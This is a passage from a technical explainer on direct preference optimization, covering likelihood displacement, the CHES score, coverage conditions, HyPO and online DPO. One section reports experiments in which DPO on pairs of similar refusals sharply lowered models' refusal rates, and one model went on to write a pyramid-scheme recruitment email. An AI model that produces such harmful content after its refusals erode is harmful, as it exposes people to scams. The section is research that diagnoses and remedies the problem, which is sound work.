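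Training a model to prefer one of two similar responses can make the opposite response the most likely. Suppose "Yes", "No" and "Never" sit at +1, −1 and −2 on a scale of agreement, and the model scores each token by multiplying its position by a single number $h$, giving $h$, $-h$ and $-2h$. At $h=0$, each token has a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $-1-(-2)=+1$, towards "Yes". At $h=1$, "No" is 2.7 times as likely as "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has a probability of 84%, compared with 11% for "No" and 4% for "Never".

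In general, the log-probability of the chosen token changes at a rate proportional to

$$m-(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,W_w\!\cdot W_l-\sum_{z\neq w,l}\pi_z\,W_z\!\cdot(W_w-W_l),$$

where $\pi_v$ is the current probability of token $v$ and $m$, which is never negative, collects the upward pushes. The middle term lowers the chosen token if its vector resembles the rejected one's. The sum lowers it further if other likely tokens lie in the direction of the difference.

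Razin and colleagues tested this by training three models on one prompt at a time for 100 steps. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement, and the answer was a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its steepest, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

The detailed results make this example less alarming. "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average by the fifth step, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to versions of "no" with a leading space, which mean the same as "No". The reported falls are measured from a high point to a later low point, so a token can fall sharply and still finish above its starting value. In the runs that trained models to prefer "Yes" to "No", OLMo's probability for "Yes" fell from 96% to 27% in its largest drop but ended 18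 percentage points higher than it began. The experiment still shows that one pair is enough to move probability to an opposite answer, at least for a while.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

In a longer response, the model computes a new hidden embedding before each token but uses the same token vectors to compute scores every time. Lowering a token's score at one point in the rejected response therefore also lowers that token's score wherever the chosen response has a similar hidden embedding.

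To add up these effects, Razin and colleagues treated every hidden embedding as something training could adjust freely. Each pair of positions then contributes the dot product of its two embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive across the models and datasets they checked, so they set all of them to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

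$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

where $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The dot product estimates how far pushing down the rejected response lowers the chosen one. The squared length estimates how far pushing up the chosen response raises it. A higher score predicts a larger fall.

Because these are sums, length affects the score. Suppose the average embedding is $(3,1)$ in the chosen response and $(3,0)$ in the rejected one. If both have ten tokens, the score is $900-1{,}000=-100$. If the rejected response has twenty, the score rises to $1{,}800-1{,}000=800$. The length-normalised version uses averages instead of sums and gives $9-10=-1$ in both cases.

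To check the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained each model separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. For every model, the higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, it rose. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

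This test used the version without length normalisation, and high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. The difference in length alone might therefore have predicted some of the same pattern.

### Edit distance and other explanations

An earlier explanation for why the chosen response becomes less likely is that the two responses differ by only a few edits. A typical example is a pair of maths solutions that differ by a minus sign. Pal and colleagues (2024) showed in controlled settings that training on such pairs can have this effect, and proposed a modified loss, DPOP, to prevent it.

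Edit distance did badly at finding troublesome pairs in ordinary data. When Razin and colleagues repeated their ranking test with length-adjusted edit distance in place of the CHES score, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases in likelihood were small. The similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings did no better. Two refusals can share few words and still have similar representations throughout, so a developer who removes only near-duplicate text will miss such pairs.

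The single-prompt experiment shows that the chosen response can become less likely without a large dataset, limited model capacity, or the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO, all of which other researchers had blamed. The effect appeared with one training example, in an 8-billion-parameter model, and in base models without that fine-tuning. More pairs can still make it worse. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, a pair can lower the probability of the chosen response to a different prompt even when the two pairs have no response in common.

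In an experiment on 64 prompts, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair made the chosen response and others of similar meaning more likely, made the rejected response less likely, and barely changed unrelated responses. When a step covered many pairs, their effects interfered with one another, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement.

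A response's probability can rise after one training step and still fall later on the same pair. In Razin and colleagues' single-prompt runs, "Yes" first gained probability and then lost some of it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a similar pattern for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, in which the log-probability of the chosen response rises slowly and then declines, while the log-probability of the rejected response falls throughout.

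### Training a model to refuse, and getting the reverse

The most serious example comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. They used about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and had each model write two responses per prompt at temperature 1. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both responses were refusals or neither was, a reward model picked the winner. They trained each model with DPO on its own pairs from 85% of the prompts.

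The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data contained no examples of helpful behaviour that might have competed with refusing.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On one prompt, which asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama's two responses declined in slightly different words. After training, Llama wrote the email. Lowering the probability of one refusal had also weakened the tendency to refuse, which both responses shared.

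The reward model's ranking of refusals probably did not cause the drop in refusal rate, because picking the winner at random gave similar results. When Razin and colleagues trained on only the pairs with two refusals, or only those with two non-refusals, the rate dropped about as much as it had with the full dataset.

All these pairs were on-policy when training began, so sampling from the policy does not prevent the problem. It is especially relevant to repeated rounds of DPO, because a model that has already learned to refuse will often produce two refusals. Drawing more candidates helps. If the model refuses a prompt 75% of the time, two independent samples will include both a refusal and a non-refusal 38% of the time, and eight will include both 90% of the time.

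### Better pairs or a supervised term

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.
- They kept all the pairs but added a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the loss. It penalises the policy directly if the chosen response becomes less likely, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.
- They replaced the pairs with human-labelled responses from a varied set of models, always pairing a chosen refusal with a rejected non-refusal.

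The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses in each training set.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose the most of the first three |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on responses from varied models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

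Filtering raised refusals more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen responses still became much less likely with filtering and became more likely with the supervised term. The change in the chosen response's probability is therefore a poor measure of whether training has done harm. After filtering, much of the lost probability presumably went to other refusals.

The filtered dataset contained only 18 or 19 pairs, 5% of the roughly 370 training pairs. The comparison doesn't include a random selection of the same size, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

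The low-scoring pairs mostly contained one refusal and one non-refusal. For a task like this, a developer could use the judge's labels to select such pairs without computing a CHES score. The score should be more useful when the relevant categories are hard to label, but Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by it improves general instruction following.

The pairs from varied models always contained a refusal and a non-refusal, while the self-generated pairs usually did not, so the experiment doesn't show that the variety of models made the difference. Wang and colleagues, who paired the best and worst of several responses, found that models trained on their own responses were the safest. The two results are compatible if a clear contrast within pairs matters more than where the responses come from.

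### Changing the loss

DPOP, the loss from Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty inside the usual DPO comparison:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

The penalty is zero unless the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference policy.

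Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead reduce the push against the rejected response. They multiply its log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-f\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The next table applies these losses to the opening example, in which the chosen response falls from −40 to −48 and the rejected one from −41 to −60, with $\beta=0.1$.

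| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.9$ | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| DPOP, $\lambda=2$ | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| DPO with a supervised term, $\lambda=0.1$ | 4.69 | 5.09 |

The change raises the loss under DPOP and with the supervised term. Under DPO-Shift it still lowers the loss, but by less, and $f$ would have to be below 0.42 for this particular change to raise it.

Yang and colleagues show that the chosen response's log-probability after a single step with their loss differs from its value after a DPO step by $(1-f)$ times a term that depends on how closely the gradients of the two responses align. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, this term was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so lowering $f$ usually raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to DPO, but it also shrinks the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. When $f$ was raised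 to 1.05, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

The DPO-Shift experiments trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback with 16 settings each, ten with a fixed $f$ and six in which $f$ changed during training. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers to conversational questions out of 10, DPO scored 6.51 for Llama and 6.88 for Qwen, and the best DPO-Shift settings scored 6.74 and 7.04. Seven of the 16 settings beat DPO for Llama and three did for Qwen, so part of the gain may come from reporting the best of many attempts. At $f=0.5$, the scores were 6.12 and 6.15, well below DPO's.

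Yang and colleagues also measured perplexity on chosen responses held back for testing. Perplexity is higher when the model finds a text less likely, and it was 4.5 with DPO-Shift and 19.0 with DPO. This confirms that DPO-Shift keeps the chosen responses more likely, but it isn't separate evidence that the method gives better answers. In their head-to-head comparison, the judge saw a reference answer and took closeness to it into account, which also favours a method that stays near the chosen responses.

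*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) examines DPO with a supervised term and length normalisation. The implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio that DPO uses in place of a reward, stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 for chosen responses but fell to −14.2 for rejected ones. A supervised term should have this effect, but the paper had no run without the term for comparison. It also cites Li (2026), who found that none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple testing, so a new loss is a doubtful first remedy for a dataset full of near-identical pairs.

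Recent work also changes the loss to prevent both responses from losing probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the KL penalty that do this, and *ACPO* (2026) uses asymmetric constraints in models that handle images as well as text.

### When a fall does no harm

Some loss of probability is unavoidable when the responses come from the reference policy. Averaged over fresh samples from it, the log-ratio is

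$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0.$$

The average drop in log-probability during training, measured on samples from the reference policy, is KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), where π_ref is the reference policy and π_θ is the trained one. It is zero only if training has not changed the policy. If both responses in each pair are samples from the reference policy, then on average the chosen ones can gain log-probability only if the rejected ones lose at least as much. This holds for new samples, but training can still raise the log-probability of the particular responses it has seen by memorising them.

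Any single long response is also very unlikely before training. At a log-probability of −40, the chosen response in the opening example would appear about once in $2\times10^{17}$ samples, so users would notice a change only if the model stopped giving that kind of answer. When many good answers exist, the probability can move to another of them, which may be why DPO often works well for general instruction following despite displacement. In maths, few complete answers are correct, so most of the answers that could gain probability are wrong.

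Song and colleagues go further and argue that the chosen answer's probability can fall while the model extrapolates usefully. Suppose the model represents the quality of three answers to the same prompt as 1, 2 and 3, and the data compares only the first two. If each answer starts with a probability of one third and training moves the policy one unit towards higher quality, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. The second answer, which was the chosen one, loses probability to the third, which is better but was not in the data.

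As in the experiment with bold headings, training has moved the policy past the chosen response. Here the result is a better answer, but in the "No" over "Never" example it is "Yes", and the loss on the pair can't be used to tell these cases apart.

### What to log during training

Many training runs report only the loss and the reward margin, and both can improve throughout a harmful run. The following records make displacement visible and help to show whether it matters:

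- *The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, separately.* Record them against the reference policy, both in total and per token, on training pairs and on pairs held back for testing. Measure them throughout the run, because the chosen response may rise before it falls.
- *The share of pairs whose chosen response has become less likely.* An average can hide a small group with very large falls. Splitting the pairs by CHES score, or by whether both responses belong to the same category, shows where the falls come from.
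- *The log-probability of a few responses outside the pairs.* For some prompts, write a paraphrase of the chosen response and an answer with the opposite meaning. If the paraphrase holds steady while the chosen response falls, the fall is probably benign. If the opposite answer gains, stop and inspect the data.
- *The behaviour that training is meant to change.* Sample new responses to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and measure the refusal rate, the share of correct answers or whatever else the pairs should improve.

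The decision to intervene should depend on the model's measured behaviour, since refusals improved after filtering even as the chosen responses became less likely. If behaviour gets worse, the remedy is to return to the last good checkpoint and remove the pairs whose responses fall into the same category. If too few pairs remain, the options are to draw more candidates for those prompts, or to add a supervised term and check that the behaviour recovers along with the log-probabilities.

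## What a fixed dataset cannot teach

A dataset can leave out a whole kind of response even if the two responses in every pair are clearly different. Training then changes how often the model gives that kind of response, even though the data contains no evidence about its quality.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset compares only A with B, and judges prefer A two times out of three. At $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives A twice as often as B. Both of these policies do:

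| Policy | A | B | C | A-to-B ratio | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 2 | 1.81 |

The second policy produces C 91% of the time, although no judge has seen C. By the formula for the optimal policy, the first policy is right if C's reward is 0.3 points below A's, and the second is right if C's reward is 4.2 points above A's. More labels on A and B would only make the ratio between them more precise.

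If the model had a separate score for each response, gradient descent from this reference policy would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and stop at about (0.60, 0.30, 0.09). But a language model uses the same parameters for every response, so a step on A and B can also substantially raise or lower C's probability.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports such a shift in a small test with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that was missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model trained for PPO also overrated missing responses, but PPO kept them rare because its KL penalty applied to the responses the policy generated.

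Evidence from language models is less direct. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell during DPO, and *3D-Properties* (2024) lists as a known problem of DPO that tokens appearing in neither response become more probable. Like other cases of likelihood displacement, these shifts may be harmless.

The outcome was much worse on competitive programming problems. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on correct and incorrect solutions from an existing dataset. Before DPO, the fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the test problems, using ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples. After DPO it solved none and often wrote meaningless code, while PPO raised the rate to 22.4%. Missing responses probably don't fully explain DPO's failure, because DPO on newly sampled solutions reached only 3.2%.

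### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues define two versions of coverage for pairs sampled from the reference policy. *Global coverage* holds if there is a finite number $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

This is true if the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. In the example, the largest ratio comes from a policy that always gives response C, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}=1/0.10=10$. If the reference policy never gave C, no finite $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ would satisfy the condition. For long responses, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is finite but enormous, because each response is very unlikely.

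*Local coverage* makes the same demand only of policies close to the reference:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\varepsilon}\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ with }\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first policy in the table has to meet this condition and the second doesn't. Fewer policies have to meet it, so $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

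Both definitions describe the sampling distribution, not the finite dataset. Even with $C_{\mathrm{glo}}=10$, ten samples would miss C about 35% of the time. Poor coverage therefore means more data is needed, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a worst-case lower bound of this kind for every offline method.

### Why DPO needs the stronger condition

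Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning with a reward model. They assume that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with a bounded reward, and that both methods learn this reward with an average squared error of at most $\epsilon$ on responses from the reference policy. For DPO, the learned reward is its implicit reward.

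DPO can fit the preference data accurately and still drift from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy never produces response C, and DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both A and B. The errors are equal, so they cancel in the DPO loss. But at $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives each of A and B $e^{-0.01/0.1}\approx0.905$ times its optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, so the objective DPO was meant to maximise is minus infinity.

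In online reinforcement learning, the KL penalty on fresh samples would catch a policy that started giving C. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

This follows from the formula for the optimal policy, whose log-ratio to the reference policy is $\hat r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. The first term is at most $R'/\beta$ and $\log Z(x)$ is at least $-R'/\beta$, so the log-ratio is at most $2R'/\beta$. Local coverage with $\varepsilon=2R'/\beta$ is therefore enough.

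In both cases, the shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most on the order of $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $C$ is $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for DPO and $C_{2R'/\beta}$ for reinforcement learning. The coefficient $C$ appears because an error on a rare response adds little to the average error under the reference policy but can matter a great deal if the new policy gives that response often.

Reinforcement learning would fail in the same way if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. Developers usually clip or normalise these scores, whereas standard DPO has no comparable limit on its implicit reward.

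The advantage can be small in practice. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL limit is 20, which allows a policy to always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 485 million tries. Song and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning needs even local coverage. Tang and colleagues (2024) report evidence that coverage alone does not explain the gap between online and offline training.

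### How later work has refined these conditions

An obvious objection is that the failure requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models don't assign to any token. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also disputes that DPO would move probability to such responses, and proves that a response missing from both the reference policy and the data stays at zero. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO optimum is unique when every response has a positive probability under both the sampling distribution and the reference policy. Under that condition, unlimited data would break the tie between the two policies in the example.

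When estimates are imperfect, very small probabilities cause much the same trouble as zeros, as another construction by Song and colleagues shows. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the implicit reward is 10 points too high for one that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 tries. The average squared error is only $100/10{,}000=0.01$, yet at $\beta=1$ the resulting policy gives that response 69% of the time.

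These constructions show that accuracy on the data does not rule out a bad policy, but they don't show that training would find such a policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, raise this doubt about Song and colleagues' main example. They also give an example in which DPO fails despite good global coverage. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each with probability 1/3, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}=3$. The trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the first more likely always makes the second less likely.

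The outcome depends on which responses the judges compare. If nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third, DPO raises $\theta$ because the first one usually wins. At $\beta=1$, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to about 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. If most labels compare the first response with the second, the probability of the best one rises to about 51%. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes an accurate implicit reward, because a policy with one parameter can't represent these three rewards. But a developer should check which kinds of response are compared with each other, as well as which kinds appear in the dataset.

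*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty itself is too weak. Suppose a policy gives a certain response 1% of the time and the reference policy gives it one time in a million. The ratio of the two probabilities is 10,000, but the KL divergence can be as low as 0.08 because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. Averaging the ratio itself over the policy's responses gives about 101.

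χPO changes one line of DPO to add a χ² divergence penalty, which is based on the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. Its guarantee depends on how well the data covers the policy one hopes to match, not every possible policy. The need for global coverage is therefore a weakness of DPO and similar losses, not of all offline training. The χPO paper also shows that adding a supervised term on samples from the reference policy to DPO does not, in general, give the same guarantee. But χPO's own guarantee is weak when the policy one hopes to match is much better and the data barely covers it.

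### When training generalises to a missing response

Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step leaves the likelihood of a high-reward response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. DPO indeed does nothing to raise that likelihood directly, but the theorem doesn't hold exactly for real language models, because updates to shared parameters also change the probabilities of responses outside the data.

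This sharing makes preference training useful beyond its examples. Suppose the preferred explanation in each blue-sky pair is one that a ten-year-old can follow. If the model represents simplicity similarly across explanations, training can also raise the probability of a simple explanation that no judge has seen.

Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numerical features. The reward was a weighted sum of the features. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 responses, leaving out the best response. Under both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the probability of the preferred responses fell on average, while the probability of the best response rose.

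This worked because the 50 responses varied in all 16 features, so the comparisons provided evidence about every weight. Covering the features is a weaker requirement than covering complete responses. Kim and colleagues use a measure of feature coverage that compares how much responses vary in each direction in feature space under the sampling policy and under the target. They note that the resulting coverage coefficient may be far smaller than the largest probability ratio.

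Song and colleagues then removed the shared features. They assigned random rewards to 500 responses and drew 10,000 training pairs from the first half. DPO raised the average probability of the responses in the other half, although the training pairs contained no information about their rewards. This result probably depends on the starting point or the optimiser, because plain gradient descent that starts from a uniform policy, with a separate score for each response, would lower that average.

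A language model lies somewhere between the two experiments, and a developer can't easily check whether the pairs cover the features that matter. If no blue-sky pair compares an explanation that suggests an experiment with one that doesn't, the labels don't show whether children prefer experiments. Training may still change how often the model suggests them, for example because those explanations also tend to be longer. The model can also generalise in the wrong direction, as in the earlier "No" and "Never" example.

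### HyPO

Song and colleagues propose a partial remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It trains on the fixed pairs with the usual DPO loss, but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of existing pairs. The current policy then generates new responses to prompts from the dataset, and a KL penalty lowers the probability of those that have become much more likely than under the reference policy. The new responses need no labels or reward model. In the A, B and C example, the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the first policy, whose KL divergence is 0.05, compared with 1.81 for the other.

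The first experiment fine-tuned two small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three random seeds for each method. The second fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, training only its last four layers.

| Model and measure | Before preference training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, GPT-4 win rate | – | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL divergence | – | 44.9 | 27.1 |
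| Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 win rate | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL divergence | – | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
| Llama 3 8B, average of five benchmarks | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.5 |

The clearest result is the fall in KL divergence, which HyPO directly targets. It also kept the 2.8-billion-parameter model closer to the reference over five passes through the data. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller Pythia model, where the standard deviation across seeds was about 2.5 points for each method.

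In the chat experiment, HyPO avoided the drop in MT-Bench score seen with DPO but didn't improve on the original model. HyPO also had a penalty on response length that DPO lacked, so the online KL term may not account for the whole difference.

HyPO training takes longer because the model has to generate text throughout. On four GPUs, summarisation runs took four to five hours instead of one to two, and on eight GPUs, the chat run took 18 hours instead of three. HyPO's summarisation win rate was still below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better to new responses, an advantage their theory doesn't account for.

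Fresh, unlabelled samples can show that the policy has drifted, but not whether it has improved. In the A, B and C example, HyPO would keep C near its original 10% even if C were by far the best response. The similarly named method in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) instead combines offline pairs with new labelled comparisons, which can show that C is better.

A developer using HyPO already has the samples needed to decide what to label. Sorting some of them into groups, as in the check before labelling, shows which kinds of response have become more common without appearing in the dataset's pairs. Responses of those kinds are the first to send to a judge, each paired with a response of a kind the dataset already covers.

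## Drawing new candidates from the model as it trains

Instead of labelling fresh samples once, a developer can train on them and then sample again. Each round of this loop has four steps:

1. Draw two or more responses per prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask a judge to compare them, and form preference pairs.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss on the new pairs.
4. Return to the first step with the updated policy.

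In iterative DPO, a round usually covers thousands of prompts, and a run has only a few rounds. In fully online DPO, each round is a single update, so a run has thousands of rounds.

A language model can label new responses between one update and the next, which people can't do. Guo and colleagues (2024) used one as the judge in an early version of the online loop, described in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, and trained models from Google's PaLM 2 family. Kim and colleagues followed Guo's summarisation set-up with open models and confirmed the finding that DPO on a fixed dataset soon stops improving.

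### Setting up the loop

The batch size, meaning the number of responses drawn at a time, determines how old the samples are when training uses them. If each update uses 64 responses and the developer draws 256 at a time, the last of the four updates uses samples from a policy that is three updates old. Drawing only 64 at a time means every sample comes from the current policy. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared batches of 64 to 256 when training a model with PPO to write short responses. Smaller batches improved the policy more in the same number of updates.

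Training several times on each batch reduces sampling but makes the data staler. In the same task, PPO performed about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to its mechanism for ignoring samples that no longer fit the policy. Simple fine-tuning on the best of several samples improved with two passes but got worse with many more.

The judge is often a reward model trained once on the original preference pairs. The loop then adds new responses but no new human judgements, and the judge becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses the judge was trained on. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, observed this decline in accuracy during training. Their judge, which read both responses together, also slightly favoured one position. Online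 training easily exploited this bias, so they scored each pair in both orders and compared the results.

A reward model can also provide soft labels, which give the Bradley-Terry probability that a response wins instead of treating the win as certain. Kim and colleagues prove that learning from reward differences needs fewer samples than learning from noisy win-or-lose labels, but any error in the reward model remains. In their chat experiment, however, on-policy training with soft labels scored 44.0% on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds, compared with 45.4% for ordinary on-policy DPO.

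The developer must also decide whether the reference policy stays fixed. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the starting model $\pi_0$. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as the reference and solves its objective exactly, the result after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Moving the reference to the latest model at each of $K$ rounds has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, their rewards differ by 0.1 and $\beta=0.1$. With a fixed reference, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. After five rounds with a moving reference, it is 148 times as likely.

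Kim and colleagues tested this with REBEL, a method that fits the policy to reward differences and moves the reference each round. Its AlpacaEval score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and was 42.9% in the fifth, while a version that corrects for the moving reference reached 44.1%. These differences are in the predicted direction but small for a test with 805 questions.

The work of sampling and labelling grows with the number of rounds. With 50,000 prompts and two responses to each, three rounds require 300,000 responses and 150,000 comparisons. At one minute per comparison, human labelling would take 2,500 hours, and training has to wait for the labels after every round. With an automated judge, generating the responses can become the largest part of the work, as it did for HyPO.

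### How one batch improves the next

Suppose a developer has 10,000 science questions from children, the policy suggests an experiment in 1% of its explanations, and judges prefer explanations with an experiment. With four samples per question, about 390 of the 10,000 candidate sets contain at least one such explanation. If training on these sets raises the rate to 5%, about 1,850 sets contain one in the next round. At a rate of 20%, about 5,900 do. If the developer kept sampling from the starting model, the number would stay at about 390.

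For redrawing to work, the first round must contain some of the better responses, or at least some that share their useful features. If the policy suggested an experiment once in a million responses, the first 40,000 samples would have only about a 4% chance of including such a response. Redrawing alone would be a poor way to find these responses, and the developer would need to search for them deliberately, for instance with an exploration bonus.

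The benefit also shrinks as the policy learns, because sets that contain both kinds of explanation become rare again.

Kim and colleagues turn this into a theory of how coverage changes during training. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the features' variance under the optimal policy (the target) to their variance under the sampling policy. For a single yes-or-no feature that appears in a share $p$ of responses, the variance is $p(1-p)$. If the target policy would suggest an experiment half the time, the coefficient is

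$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.01\times0.99}\approx25$$

for a sampler that does so 1% of the time. It falls to 5.3 at 5% and 1.6 at 20%. The number of labels needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the coefficient, so a label from the second round is worth nearly five from the first.

With many features, Kim and colleagues track the distance $r_k$ between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. With $n$ new pairs, the next distance is at most

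$$r_{k+1}=\sqrt{\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}},$$

where $A$ collects terms such as the number of features and the required confidence. A shorter distance means better coverage, which shortens the next distance further.

$C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$, which is about 2,980 at a starting distance of 4. If $A/n=1/3{,}000$, the formula gives distances of 1.0, 0.05 and 0.02 after the first three rounds. It gives 0.58 for a single batch three times as large drawn from the starting policy.

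Under Kim and colleagues' lower bound for offline methods, getting within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target can require on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs from the starting policy, where $R$ is the starting distance. On-policy DPO requires about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(R)\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

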